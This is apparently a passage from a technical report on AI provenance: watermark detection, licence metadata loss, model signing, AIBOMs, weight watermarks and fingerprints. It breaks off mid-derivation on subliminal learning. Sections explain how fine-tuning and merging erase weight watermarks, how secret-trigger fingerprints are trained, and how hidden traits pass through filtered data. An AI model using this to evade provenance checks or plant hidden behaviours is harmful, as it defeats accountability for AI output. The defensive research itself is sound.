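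The search works less well when an author scatters the AI text through a document than when they paste it in as one block. In documents of 8,000 tokens, Sander and colleagues could still find the 400 tokens when they were split into three pieces, but detection deteriorated with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. Short pieces contain less evidence, and the detector needs stronger evidence because it checks so many places.

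### Light help and full authorship get the same mark

Masnick objects that a crude label like "some AI was used" puts non-native English speakers and disabled people who write with AI's help in the same group as people who use it to deceive. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

Anthropic's partial answer is that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses. If a model corrects 50 tokens in a person's 1,000-token essay, a green-list watermark like the one above would score about 0.9, far too low to report. That protects someone who only wants their punctuation corrected. But if the same person writes the essay in Polish and has the model translate it, the score is about 18, as high as if the model had also come up with the ideas. The objection is therefore strongest for the people Masnick worries about.

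A detector could report how much of a text is marked, or where, instead of a plain yes. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) addresses the first task. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, worked out limits on the second for long texts. Suppose that in a text of *n* tokens a fraction *n*^(−*p*) still carries the mark, that the model strays from its favourite token with probability *n*^(−*q*), and that the number of unlikely alternatives grows as *n*^α. A detector that judges tokens one at a time can then reliably pick out some marked tokens only if

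*p* < α and *p* + *q* < 1

A detector cannot find nearly all the watermarked passages without also flagging many unmarked ones. It could therefore highlight a few passages with confidence, but not label every word by author. Even a perfect map of who chose each word would not show who had the ideas, so an essay that a person wrote and an AI translated would still be marked throughout.

Abolishing watermarks would not spare these writers either. Other detectors work without a watermark key by looking for typical AI style. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested such detectors on a dataset of 14,700 texts and found that they often flag human writing after very slight AI polishing.

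The law also treats a hidden mark differently from a public label. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that the EU's duty to tell readers about AI-generated text generally covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty lapses if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. This exemption is reasonable for a newspaper or a company, but it doesn't stop a teacher from treating a detected watermark as proof of cheating. Educational organisations are among those that can already apply to use Anthropic's detector.

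## Source, licence and signature records of datasets and model files

AI developers train models on collections of web pages and pictures, many of which come with a copyright notice, licence terms or a signed manifest. These records don't help a model learn, so developers have little reason to keep them when preparing the data. Publishers may also sign a finished model's files, but people who run the model on their own computers typically use a converted copy that the signature doesn't cover.

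### From web page to training data

Suppose a team builds a dataset of articles and captioned photographs. The team starts with a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically. For each item, the crawler can save the address, the date and whether the site allowed crawling, which many sites state in a file called robots.txt. Every later step can remove part of this information.

| Step | What the software does | What is easily lost |
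|---|---|---|
| Collection | Downloads the page or picture | Licence terms on a separate page, and the site's crawling rules on that date |
| Filtering | Keeps the main text and discards menus and footers | Copyright lines and licence links, which are often in the footer |
| Deduplication | Keeps one of several identical copies | The addresses and licences of the other copies |
| Resizing | Saves each picture again at a standard size | The creator's name, the copyright field and any C2PA manifest |
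| Merging | Combines several datasets into one table | Fields that only some of the datasets have, and differences between their licences |
| Tokenizing | Turns text into numbers and cuts it into equal lengths | The link between each passage and its source |

Teams can avoid these losses by giving each item an identifier and keeping its source information in a separate table. This takes storage and engineering work, and nobody notices a missing table until someone asks where an item came from.

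Deduplication can also leave an item with the wrong licence. A photograph might appear on the photographer's site with all rights reserved and be labelled free to use on a wallpaper site. If the software keeps the second copy, the dataset will list the photograph as free to use. Merging datasets can give many items the wrong licence at once if the team applies a single licence to the combined dataset.

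### A photographer asks for removal

A photographer now asks the team to delete every picture that came from her website. The team searches for her web address, but the merged table has no address column. Resizing removed the embedded metadata that contained her name. It also changed the files' hashes, so the team can't find the copies by hashing her originals.

If a rights holder sends her original pictures, the team can compute content fingerprints and look for similar ones, although the search will miss heavily cropped copies. Written work is slightly easier to find, because software can turn tokens back into text and search for a sentence. But both methods require the rights holder to supply the works. Nobody can fulfil the simpler request to remove everything from one site.

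Finding the models is harder still. Hugging Face has a metadata field for listing a model's training datasets, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models had it filled in. If 200 models used the photographer's pictures and their makers declared datasets at that rate, a search would find about 14. Popular models are better documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found some dataset information for 39.35% of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. At that rate, the search would find about 79 of the 200.

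Even when a model's dataset field is filled in, the name given may not be enough to identify the dataset. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from the models they studied and could not match 2,321 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face. Many of the names were incomplete, for example because they left out the organisation that published the dataset.

### Audits of dataset licences

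Researchers have tried to reconstruct such records by hand. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), guided by legal and AI experts, traced the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. Jewitt and colleagues report that the audit found many datasets with no explicit licence documentation, and some permissive labels that conflicted with the terms of the underlying sources.

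In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether datasets with a permissive label also contain the documents that the licence requires. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and the copyright notice. The audit covered datasets and models on Hugging Face and software applications on GitHub.

| Permissively labelled items | Number checked | With full licence text | With licence text and copyright notice |
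|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The gap between the two sites probably exists because programmers on GitHub customarily add a file named LICENSE, whereas Hugging Face asks uploaders to name a licence in the header of the model or dataset card. One popular text model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache-2.0 label without the full text, so the developers of the 907 applications in the audit that depend on it received no licence text to pass on.

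These percentages mostly reflect records that never existed, so they don't measure how much processing removes. Jewitt and colleagues measured that by taking the few datasets and models that had complete documents and checking whether the same copyright notice was still present one step later. It was present in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (28%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (6%).

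The search ignored punctuation and capitals but otherwise required matching wording, so it missed rephrased notices. These losses also may not all break a licence. Courts haven't settled whether a model counts as a copy of its training data. The audit linked an application to a model if the application's code loaded the model by name. Many such applications may download the model from Hugging Face instead of shipping a copy, and it's debatable whether redistribution terms then apply. But whatever the law requires, someone who has only the application will usually find no notice that leads back to the model's owner.

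### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. In June it published the signature format as a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

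1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens.
2. It lists the name and hash of each file.
3. It signs the whole list and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, a service that connects the signature to an existing account, such as one with Google or GitHub. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. Publishers can watch this log for signatures that someone else made in their name.

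To check a model, the user's software verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the signed list. Every entry has to match. If the signed list includes the model card, correcting a typo in the card makes the check fail even though the weights are the same.

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. Its software for running models checks automatically that the files downloaded correctly, but users have to verify the signature separately. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, also reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but that signature checks at download remain manual. A missing or broken signature may therefore go unnoticed.

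### Why converting a model voids its signature

Almost any change to how a model is stored produces files that aren't on the signed list.

| Step | Are the stored weights different? | Does the model behave differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting to another file format at the same precision | No | No, if the converter works correctly |
| Splitting one large file into several | No | No |
| Quantizing | Yes | Usually a little |
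| Merging an adapter into the model | Yes | Hardly, compared with loading the adapter separately |

An *adapter* is a small add-on that stores what fine-tuning changed. For a weight matrix *W* and input *x*, a common kind consists of two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*. A program can keep them separate and compute

*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

or save the sum *W* + *BA* as a new matrix and compute

(*W* + *BA*)*x*

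An adapter can be loaded alongside its base model or merged into it, and the results are the same apart from rounding. If the publishers of the base model and the adapter both signed their files, both signatures pass when the files are kept separate, but neither covers the merged file.

A converter that writes the new model to an empty folder will probably leave the separate signature file behind, without warning the user. If someone copies the signature file across, the signature check reports a failure. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) treats a mismatch as evidence that the model's integrity "was compromised". That warning is appropriate for a tampered model, but it would needlessly alarm someone who had only split a file to make it easier to download.

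Hashing each *tensor* (a block of weights, such as one matrix) would solve part of the problem. The hashes would still match after splitting or a change of format, as long as the converter left the numbers in each tensor alone. They would not match after quantization or merging, because those steps change the numbers. Sigstore mentions tensors as a possible unit but so far supports only whole files and pieces of files.

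The person who converts a model can sign the new files. But as Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, this signature shows only who published the converted model, not that it came from the signed original. The person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer, so users need some other way to link the converted model to the original.

### Trying to recreate a quantized file

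In principle, a user could confirm that the published copy is genuine by quantizing the signed original again and checking that the hashes match. Liu and Tsai examined whether publishers provide enough information to do this. They took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and excluded two that had no GGUF weights.

None of the remaining 198 repositories recorded how the publisher had built the quantization program, including the compiler and type of processor. GGUF has no field for this, and the model cards didn't include it either, although 19 listed the release of llama.cpp, the program that many people use to create GGUF files. Full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories, so most of the missing information was about the conversion.

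The build matters because two conversions of the same weights can produce different files without any tampering. Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights with the same release of llama.cpp on an Apple computer and a Linux computer. The files differed for three of the four formats they tried.

The cause is a tiny difference in rounding. These formats divide the weights into blocks and store each weight as a small whole number, with a shared scale for the block:

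weight ≈ scale × whole number

Some formats also add an offset. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and this search includes calculations of the form *a* · *b* + *c*. The Apple build did each calculation in one operation and rounded once, while the Linux build rounded after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two scales are almost equally good, the difference in rounding can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the numbers stored for the whole block.

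Telling the compiler not to combine the operations made all four formats identical on both machines. In the one configuration tested, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. llama.cpp doesn't use this setting by default.

Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight published files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they succeeded with one. The label "Q4_K_M", for example, suggests 4-bit storage, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision without saying so on the card. When Liu and Tsai copied these choices from the published file's header and used the right compiler setting, seven of the eight matched exactly on the Linux machine. The eighth came from an older release whose output also depended on the processor's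 instruction set.

These successes relied on the publisher's own calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same model and text, but none of its 186 sets of values matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but quantizing with the recomputed file still changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher that deletes the calibration file to save space may therefore make its model impossible to verify this way, even if it documents every other step.

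All four repositories came from one publisher that shares unusually useful information, so the trial doesn't show how often others would succeed. An attestation, a signed statement of the conversion's inputs and settings, would spare users much of the guesswork.

### How licences change in model families

A fine-tuned or quantized model normally gets its own page on Hugging Face, where the uploader chooses a licence label and writes a new model card. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences of parent and child differed in 14.98% of them.

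When licences changed, they tended to move from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" licences, which require derived works to stay open. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. A program that checks only the licence label on the child's page will accept it, even though the uploader may have had no right to grant those terms.

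Some of these changes may be legitimate, for example if the uploader had separate permission or was correcting a mistake on the parent's page. The study could compare only models whose makers had declared a parent. People who don't declare one may well be less careful with licences too, in which case 14.98% is too low for model families as a whole.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets through models to applications and tested whether the licences at each link were compatible. They found conflicts in 17.5% of dataset-to-model links and 35.5% of model-to-application links. The second figure depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. It falls to 3.2% under the European Commission's rules and to 1.1% under those from an earlier study.

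Most of the difference comes from licences written for AI models, such as those for Llama and Gemma. In 84.9% of the conflicts between models and applications, the model had such a licence and the application had a permissive one. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that general software rules overlook restrictions in these licences, which is a good reason to count them. But they also note that an application can use a different licence for its own code if it includes the model's original terms. I would therefore read 35.5% as the share of links that need checking, not as a measured rate of violations.

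The same study found that choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts. That doesn't help if a developer has trained a model on data that prohibits commercial use and a company wants to sell the result. The company needs a different model, but it can find this out only if the dataset's licence is still on record.

### Shorter model cards and missing parents

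*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derived models had a card containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not in those of merged or quantized models, which suggests that popular fine-tuning software writes the cards.

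A shorter card is less of a problem if it links to the parent's card, but only 29.6% of the models in the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues declared a parent. Some of the others have no parent to declare. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats the parent names in configuration files as unverified, because people often fill them in by hand or software exports them automatically. A name can also be useless because it refers to something on the developer's own system, such as a local folder, that matches no public model.

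The text of a model card sometimes names the model's parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined HuggingBench, a collection of test data that includes the task of finding a model's parent. The researchers who released HuggingBench had removed the structured header from each card, where an uploader can declare the parent. Choosing the first other model named in the remaining text still gave the right parent in 54.2% of 2,055 cases. A trained method that used only the network of links between models got 44.2% right on its first guess.

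Information missing from a blank or deleted field can sometimes be recovered, but this takes work. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, annotators with a computer science background sometimes had to read papers and search GitHub to find out whether a model was derived from another and whether its training data was documented. If nobody recorded the parent model's name anywhere, investigators have to look for evidence in the weights.

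### AI bills of materials

An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of a model's components and documentation. It can include the model's datasets, licence, parent model and known limitations. Companies already use similar lists for ordinary software to find out which of their products contain a faulty component.

Erfan and colleagues used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate an AIBOM for each of the 97,940 models in their study. They then counted how many had each kind of information.

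| Field | AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Required fields, such as format and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% (211 models) |

The tool produces a valid AI bill of materials (AIBOM) even if the uploader leaves the dataset or licence blank, because neither field is required. A company that asks its suppliers for an AIBOM can therefore receive one without this information, and software that checks only the format will accept it. A missing description is even harder to notice, because placeholder text makes the field look complete.

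Several other fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty for every model. It's hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 model cards mentions intended use, so the tool probably failed to extract the information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear. Someone who has only the AIBOM therefore can't tell whether the uploader never supplied the missing information or the conversion to an AIBOM lost it.

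The tool also scores each AIBOM's completeness out of 100. The average was 54.31, and 269 models shared the highest score of 68.7. Many of these were GGUF files, a format that has no field for how the publisher built the quantization program. A quantized copy can get the highest score even though users have no practical way to connect it to the signed original.

A completed field may also be wrong. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A developer could sign the finished list, but the signature would only help detect later changes, not a parent model that was already named incorrectly.

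AIBOM tools could at least record "none", "unknown" or "not extracted" instead of leaving the field blank in all three cases. The photographer still couldn't find every model trained on her pictures, but she would know which developers to ask.

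## Watermarks and fingerprints in model weights after modification

A company that runs its own chatbot controls the program that picks each word, so it can put a text watermark into that program. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because anyone can download the weights and generate text with their own software. A hobbyist who uses different software from the developer's will lose a green-list watermark without knowing it existed. To watermark the text regardless of the software, the developer has to build the mark into the weights, where fine-tuning, merging and quantization can damage it.

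### Two ways to mark the weights

Developers can train a watermark into a model by distillation. They start with two copies of the model. The first has an ordinary green-list watermark in its sampling program, and the second learns to imitate the first's watermarked predictions. If *p* is the original model's prediction for the next token, *w* is the function that boosts the green tokens and *q* is the second copy's prediction, training minimises

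Σ KL( *w*(*p*) ‖ *q* )

over all positions in the training text, where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second copy learns to prefer green tokens without any special program, and the detector counts them with the usual z-score. Developers can also fine-tune the second copy on text that the first one wrote.

It is quicker to change the weights directly. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, draw a random number for every weight in one layer, from a bell curve with a small standard deviation σ, and add it to that weight. The list of random numbers, ξ, is the secret key. To check a text, the detector uses the original model to compute *g*, the direction in which a small change to that layer would make the text most likely. The test statistic is

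ψ = ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ / (σ‖*g*‖)

where ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ multiplies the matching entries of ξ and *g* and adds up the results. If the marked model wrote the text, *g* tends to point the same way as the key and ψ is positive. If the text came from anywhere else, it has no connection with the key, and ψ exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. This guarantee covers human writing and the output of other models too, because it relies on the key being random and makes no assumption about the text.

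GaussMark needs no training, but its signal is fairly weak. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) strengthens it by training the marked model further, with ψ as the reward and a penalty for poor writing. In 200-token passages from Qwen3-4B, this raised detection from 78.8% to 96.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, detection rose from 48% to 80%, before anyone had modified the model.

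### The first durability test

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) were the first to test systematically whether such marks survive common modifications to open models. They watermarked Llama-2-7B in several ways, modified each version with popular methods, and had each modified model continue 100 news texts for 200 tokens each. The table gives the share of continuations in which the detector found the mark, with the threshold set to flag 5% of unmarked texts.

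| Modification | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization, three methods | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights, three methods | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging with 30% of the unmarked base model | 82% | 82% |
| Merging in equal parts | 50% | 68% |
| Merging with 70% of the unmarked base model | 17% | 33% |
| Adapter fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% |
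| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

With 100 texts per test, a detection rate near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so the differences between the two watermarks are often uncertain. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is clear. A rate of 17% overstates how well a watermark survives, because the detector also flags 5% of texts that never had one.

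The merging test combines the marked model with the unmarked base model, which is harsher than most real merges. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that people usually merge models from the same family, and if the developer released only a marked model, all its descendants start out marked. They used the unmarked base model because it makes the test easy to reproduce.

A third method kept 93% detection in an equal merge. It adds a random preference for certain tokens at the end of the model, in a component that popular open models don't have. Users could remove the watermark by switching that component off, and a program that didn't recognise the component might do the same by accident.

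### Why compression spares the mark and training removes it

Gloaguen and colleagues explain that quantization and pruning preserve a watermark because these methods are designed to change a model's behaviour as little as possible, and the watermark is part of that behaviour.

For GaussMark, a rough calculation shows what each kind of change does. Suppose someone alters the marked weights by a further amount *e*. To a first approximation, the average value of ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ for text from the altered model is

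ξᵀ*F*(ξ + *e*)

where *F* is a matrix that measures how strongly changes to the weights affect the text. Rounding errors are about as likely to agree with the key as to oppose it. Over the millions of weights in a layer, their contribution ξᵀ*Fe* nearly cancels out, even if the errors are as large as the key.

An equal merge with the unmarked model removes half of the key, so *e* = −ξ/2 and the signal halves. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested this effect on a newer Llama model at a false-positive rate of 1%. GaussMark's detection rate was 89% before merging, which corresponds to an average ψ of about 3.6 if passages differ only by chance. Halving that to 1.8 should give a detection rate of 29%. They found a rate of about 34%, close to this simple prediction.

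Fine-tuning on ordinary text is worse because *e* tends to point against the key. The mark makes the model slightly worse at predicting human writing, so training on human writing tends to undo it. Zhao and colleagues took a model with a strong GaussMark watermark and trained it on human text. Detection fell from 97.0% to 88.8% after 200 steps and 72.6% after 1,000, while the model's perplexity improved from 5.79 to 5.37 (lower is better).

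How far the weights move is a poor predictor of whether a watermark survives. In Ritch's tests, 4-bit quantization moved the weights much further than a short fine-tune did, but fine-tuning is the greater danger to a watermark. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, found a similar pattern in an image generator's watermark. Random changes to the weights had to be about 30 times as large as changes in the worst possible direction before they noticeably weakened detection. The changes from ordinary fine-tuning are neither random nor aimed in the worst direction.

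Quantization sometimes weakens a watermark. Zhao and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization cut detection of their strengthened mark from 96.4% to 75.4%. They used a stricter threshold than Gloaguen and colleagues, but that can't fully explain the drop. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) used the same strict threshold and found that quantization hardly changed detection of plain GaussMark on Llama-2-7B, which went from 84.6% to 84.2%. The cause may be the smaller model or the extra training. Developers would have to test their own combination of model, watermark and quantization method.

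### Detection on the task the model was tuned for

Training on mathematics damaged the mark less than training on web text, but only because Gloaguen and colleagues tested for the mark on news. Detection was much lower when they tested the same models on mathematics. Web text erases the mark nearly everywhere because it covers many subjects, while a narrow dataset erases it mostly on its own subject.

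Scharff and colleagues tested a green-list watermark distilled into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on German, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 98.7% to 35.4% on English text and from 98.8% to 14.0% on German text. Bakshi and colleagues found a wider gap between types of text after fine-tuning a Llama-2-7B model with a distilled green-list watermark to follow instructions. The detector still found the watermark in 95.2% of news continuations, but in only 9.0% of answers to instructions.

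A model fine-tuned for customer service will mostly be used to generate customer service text, where its watermark is weakest. A developer who tests durability on news articles could therefore report a detection rate above 90% for a model whose everyday output is practically unmarked.

Longer training with the watermark helps somewhat. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 84% of marked passages instead of 73%, at a 5% false-positive rate. After the same number of steps on mathematics, it caught 91% instead of 66%. Training a large model this way would be expensive, and the detector still misses about one marked passage in six after fine-tuning on web text.

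### A watermark in the last layer

OpenStamp, the method of Bakshi and colleagues, changes only the last layer. A language model ends by multiplying its internal state *h* by a matrix *U*, which gives a score for every token. OpenStamp replaces *U* with *U* + Δ*W*, so the scores become

*Uh* + Δ*Wh*

The second term boosts the tokens on one or more of 254 fixed green lists. Bakshi and colleagues construct Δ*W* so that the choice of list depends on the meaning of the preceding text, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. The detector then computes how much more likely each token is under the marked model than under the original, and averages the logarithms of these ratios over the text:

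(1/*T*) Σ log( *p*_marked / *p*_original )

On Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp detected its watermark in 99.8% of unedited passages at a 1% false-positive rate, and in all of them after 4-bit or 8-bit quantization. After instruction tuning, it detected the watermark in 100% of news continuations and 69.9% of answers, compared with 9.0% for the distilled green list. When another model paraphrased the text, the detection rate was 90.7%. Adapter fine-tuning on web text still weakened the watermark over 2,500 steps, although it remained easier to detect than those of the three older methods in the comparison.

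The developer has to keep the original *U* secret, because anyone with both versions can subtract one from the other to recover Δ*W*. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, and outsiders have to ask the developer to run the detector. The distribution of the average for unmarked text also depends on who or what wrote the passage, so a threshold calibrated on news may give a different false-positive rate on student essays. GaussMark is less sensitive, but its false-positive rate holds for any text, which matters more if somebody wants to use the result as evidence.

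### Training a watermark to survive merging

Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to Scharff and colleagues. To prepare a watermark for this, they simulate a merge at every training step:

1. Pick a random share α between 0.1 and 1.
2. Mix the model in training, θ, with the unmarked original, θ₀, to get αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
3. Compare the mixture's predictions with those of a watermarked teacher.
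4. Adjust θ so that the mixture comes closer to the teacher.

The model learns a watermark that still works after being diluted. The table compares ordinary distillation with this method at a 1% false-positive rate. The merged model combines the German and mathematics versions in equal parts.

| Model | English (ordinary / new) | German (ordinary / new) | Mathematics (ordinary / new) |
|---|---|---|---|
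| As released | 98.7% / 98.0% | 98.8% / 99.0% | 95.8% / 96.4% |
| Fine-tuned on German | 35.4% / 33.8% | 14.0% / 17.1% | 25.0% / 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 34.9% / 36.1% | 41.4% / 39.8% | 21.4% / 24.4% |
| Merged | 34.8% / 47.0% | 21.6% / 70.4% | 8.3% / 53.0% |

With the new method, the merged model has a stronger watermark than either of its parents. Both parents inherited the same watermark, but fine-tuning changed their weights in different ways, and averaging the weights probably reduces the damage from fine-tuning more than it weakens the watermark. With ordinary distillation, merging two watermarked models left a weaker watermark on mathematics than either had alone.

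The new method does almost nothing to protect the mark against fine-tuning. Scharff and colleagues tested several fine-tuned versions, including a French one, and detection ranged from 17% to 54% across all of them. Results also vary with the model. When they merged a marked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct equally with its unmarked original, the new method raised detection from 27.4% to only 44.8%.

Both distilled watermarks also make the model's writing worse. On English text, perplexity was 3.81 for the unmarked Llama model, 5.39 with ordinary distillation and 5.69 with the new method. A developer who gives a model away has little commercial reason to accept this loss of quality.

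A watermark that survives modification can still mislead. Suppose a company releases a watermarked model, and a stranger fine-tunes it to write insults. The insults carry the company's mark, although the company never released a model that behaves this way. The mark is good evidence that a model derived from the company's wrote the text, but a detector that reports only the company's name leaves out the fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues don't consider forgery a fundamental problem for open models, since users can already get the original model to write harmful text that carries the mark. That is a reasonable view of forgery, but users' ability to do this makes the mark even less informative about who is responsible for a text.

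### Fingerprints added on purpose

A text watermark helps trace a passage, while a model fingerprint helps identify the model itself. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish fingerprints an owner adds from traits a model already has.

To add a fingerprint, the owner usually trains the model to give a set reply to a secret trigger:

- if the input is the trigger, the model gives the secret reply;
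- for any other input, it behaves as before.

The owner can later send the trigger to a suspicious chatbot and look for the reply, without access to the chatbot's weights. Each new fingerprint normally requires another training run, which is impractical for a developer who wants to give every licensee a different fingerprint. Chen and colleagues instead train a generator to produce a small adapter from a description of the trigger and reply. The developer then merges the adapter into the model.

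Ordinary fine-tuning should harm a fingerprint based on a secret trigger less than a text watermark. A watermark affects almost every sentence, so almost every training example tends to weaken it. The secret trigger is unlikely to appear in anyone's training data, so training doesn't specifically push the model to change its reply. But a fingerprint can be lost all at once. If merging or further training makes some other reply more likely, the owner sees an ordinary answer, whereas a weakened watermark can still be detected in a longer text. The software around the model can also hide the fingerprint, for example by rejecting strange inputs before they reach the model.

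Cert-LAS watermarks image generators without using a trigger. It mathematically guarantees that the owner can still verify the model after its weights change, as long as the change stays below a set size. To check a suspicious model, the owner has to submit a copy of its weights, which is easy if the model can be downloaded publicly but not if it is available only through a website.

### Traits that reveal a model's ancestry

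Inherent fingerprints need no preparation, so investigators can use them on models that are already public. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds. HuRef turns a selection of a model's weights into an image that people can compare by eye. ProFLingo and Trap search for odd strings of text that provoke a distinctive response from one model. Anyone with access to a model can find such a string and claim the model as their own, which makes inherent fingerprints weak evidence in ownership disputes. They can support the claim that two models are related, but not that a particular person made either of them.

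Comparing weights is often the most direct way to test whether one model was derived from another. In Ritch's tests, quantized and briefly fine-tuned copies stayed much closer to their originals than unrelated models do, so routine changes that ruin a text watermark may leave this similarity intact.

A small angle between two models' weights shows that they are related, but not how they are related. The angle is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. It can also fail to distinguish different kinds of descent. Going by Ritch's figures, an equal merge of a base model and its instruction-following version would be closer to each of them than a 4-bit copy typically is to its own original. An investigator needs other evidence, such as the number format or the release dates, to work out the relationship.

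### What distillation passes on

A student model does not inherit the teacher's file signatures or model card, and comparing weights can fail to show that the two models are related, as happened with Llama-3.2-1B.

A watermark in the teacher's text may pass to the student, because the student learns the teacher's word choices. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity" in a 2024 paper, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Developers use it deliberately to distil a watermark into an open model, but a company could also cause it by accident when it trains a student on a watermarked chatbot's answers.

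Zhao and colleagues measured how well a watermark survives distillation under favourable conditions. The teacher was Llama-2-7B with the strengthened GaussMark watermark, and the student was an unmarked copy of Llama-2-7B. They trained the student on about 164 million tokens of web text to match the teacher's full probabilities at each position. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the watermark in 98.2% of the teacher's passages and 91.6% of the student's.

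Most real student models get less information, because someone who collects answers from a chatbot normally sees only the chosen words, not their probabilities. The student may also be much smaller, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test smaller students. They say no watermark in model weights is known to survive when someone trains a new model from scratch on the marked output. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a student had a different teacher.

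A mark that a student model inherits from its teacher is useful evidence for a company investigating whether a competitor trained on its chatbot's answers. But the mark can mislead a reader who wants to know which model wrote an article, because it identifies the teacher even though the student wrote the text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on preferences that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, named it *subliminal learning*, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with three open models:

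1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers or chess games, which have nothing to do with owls.
3. A filter removes any answer that refers to the trait, even subtly.
4. A student, starting from the same original model as the teacher, trains on what remains.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

If the student now prefers owls, it has picked up the trait from numbers or chess moves. For comparison, the researchers also train a second student on answers from a model without the owl instruction, because any training on number lists might shift a model's favourite animal a little.

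A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let *d* be the change that gave the teacher its trait. For small changes, the teacher's output on some input differs from the student's by *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

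*s* = η*Jᵀ Jd*

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

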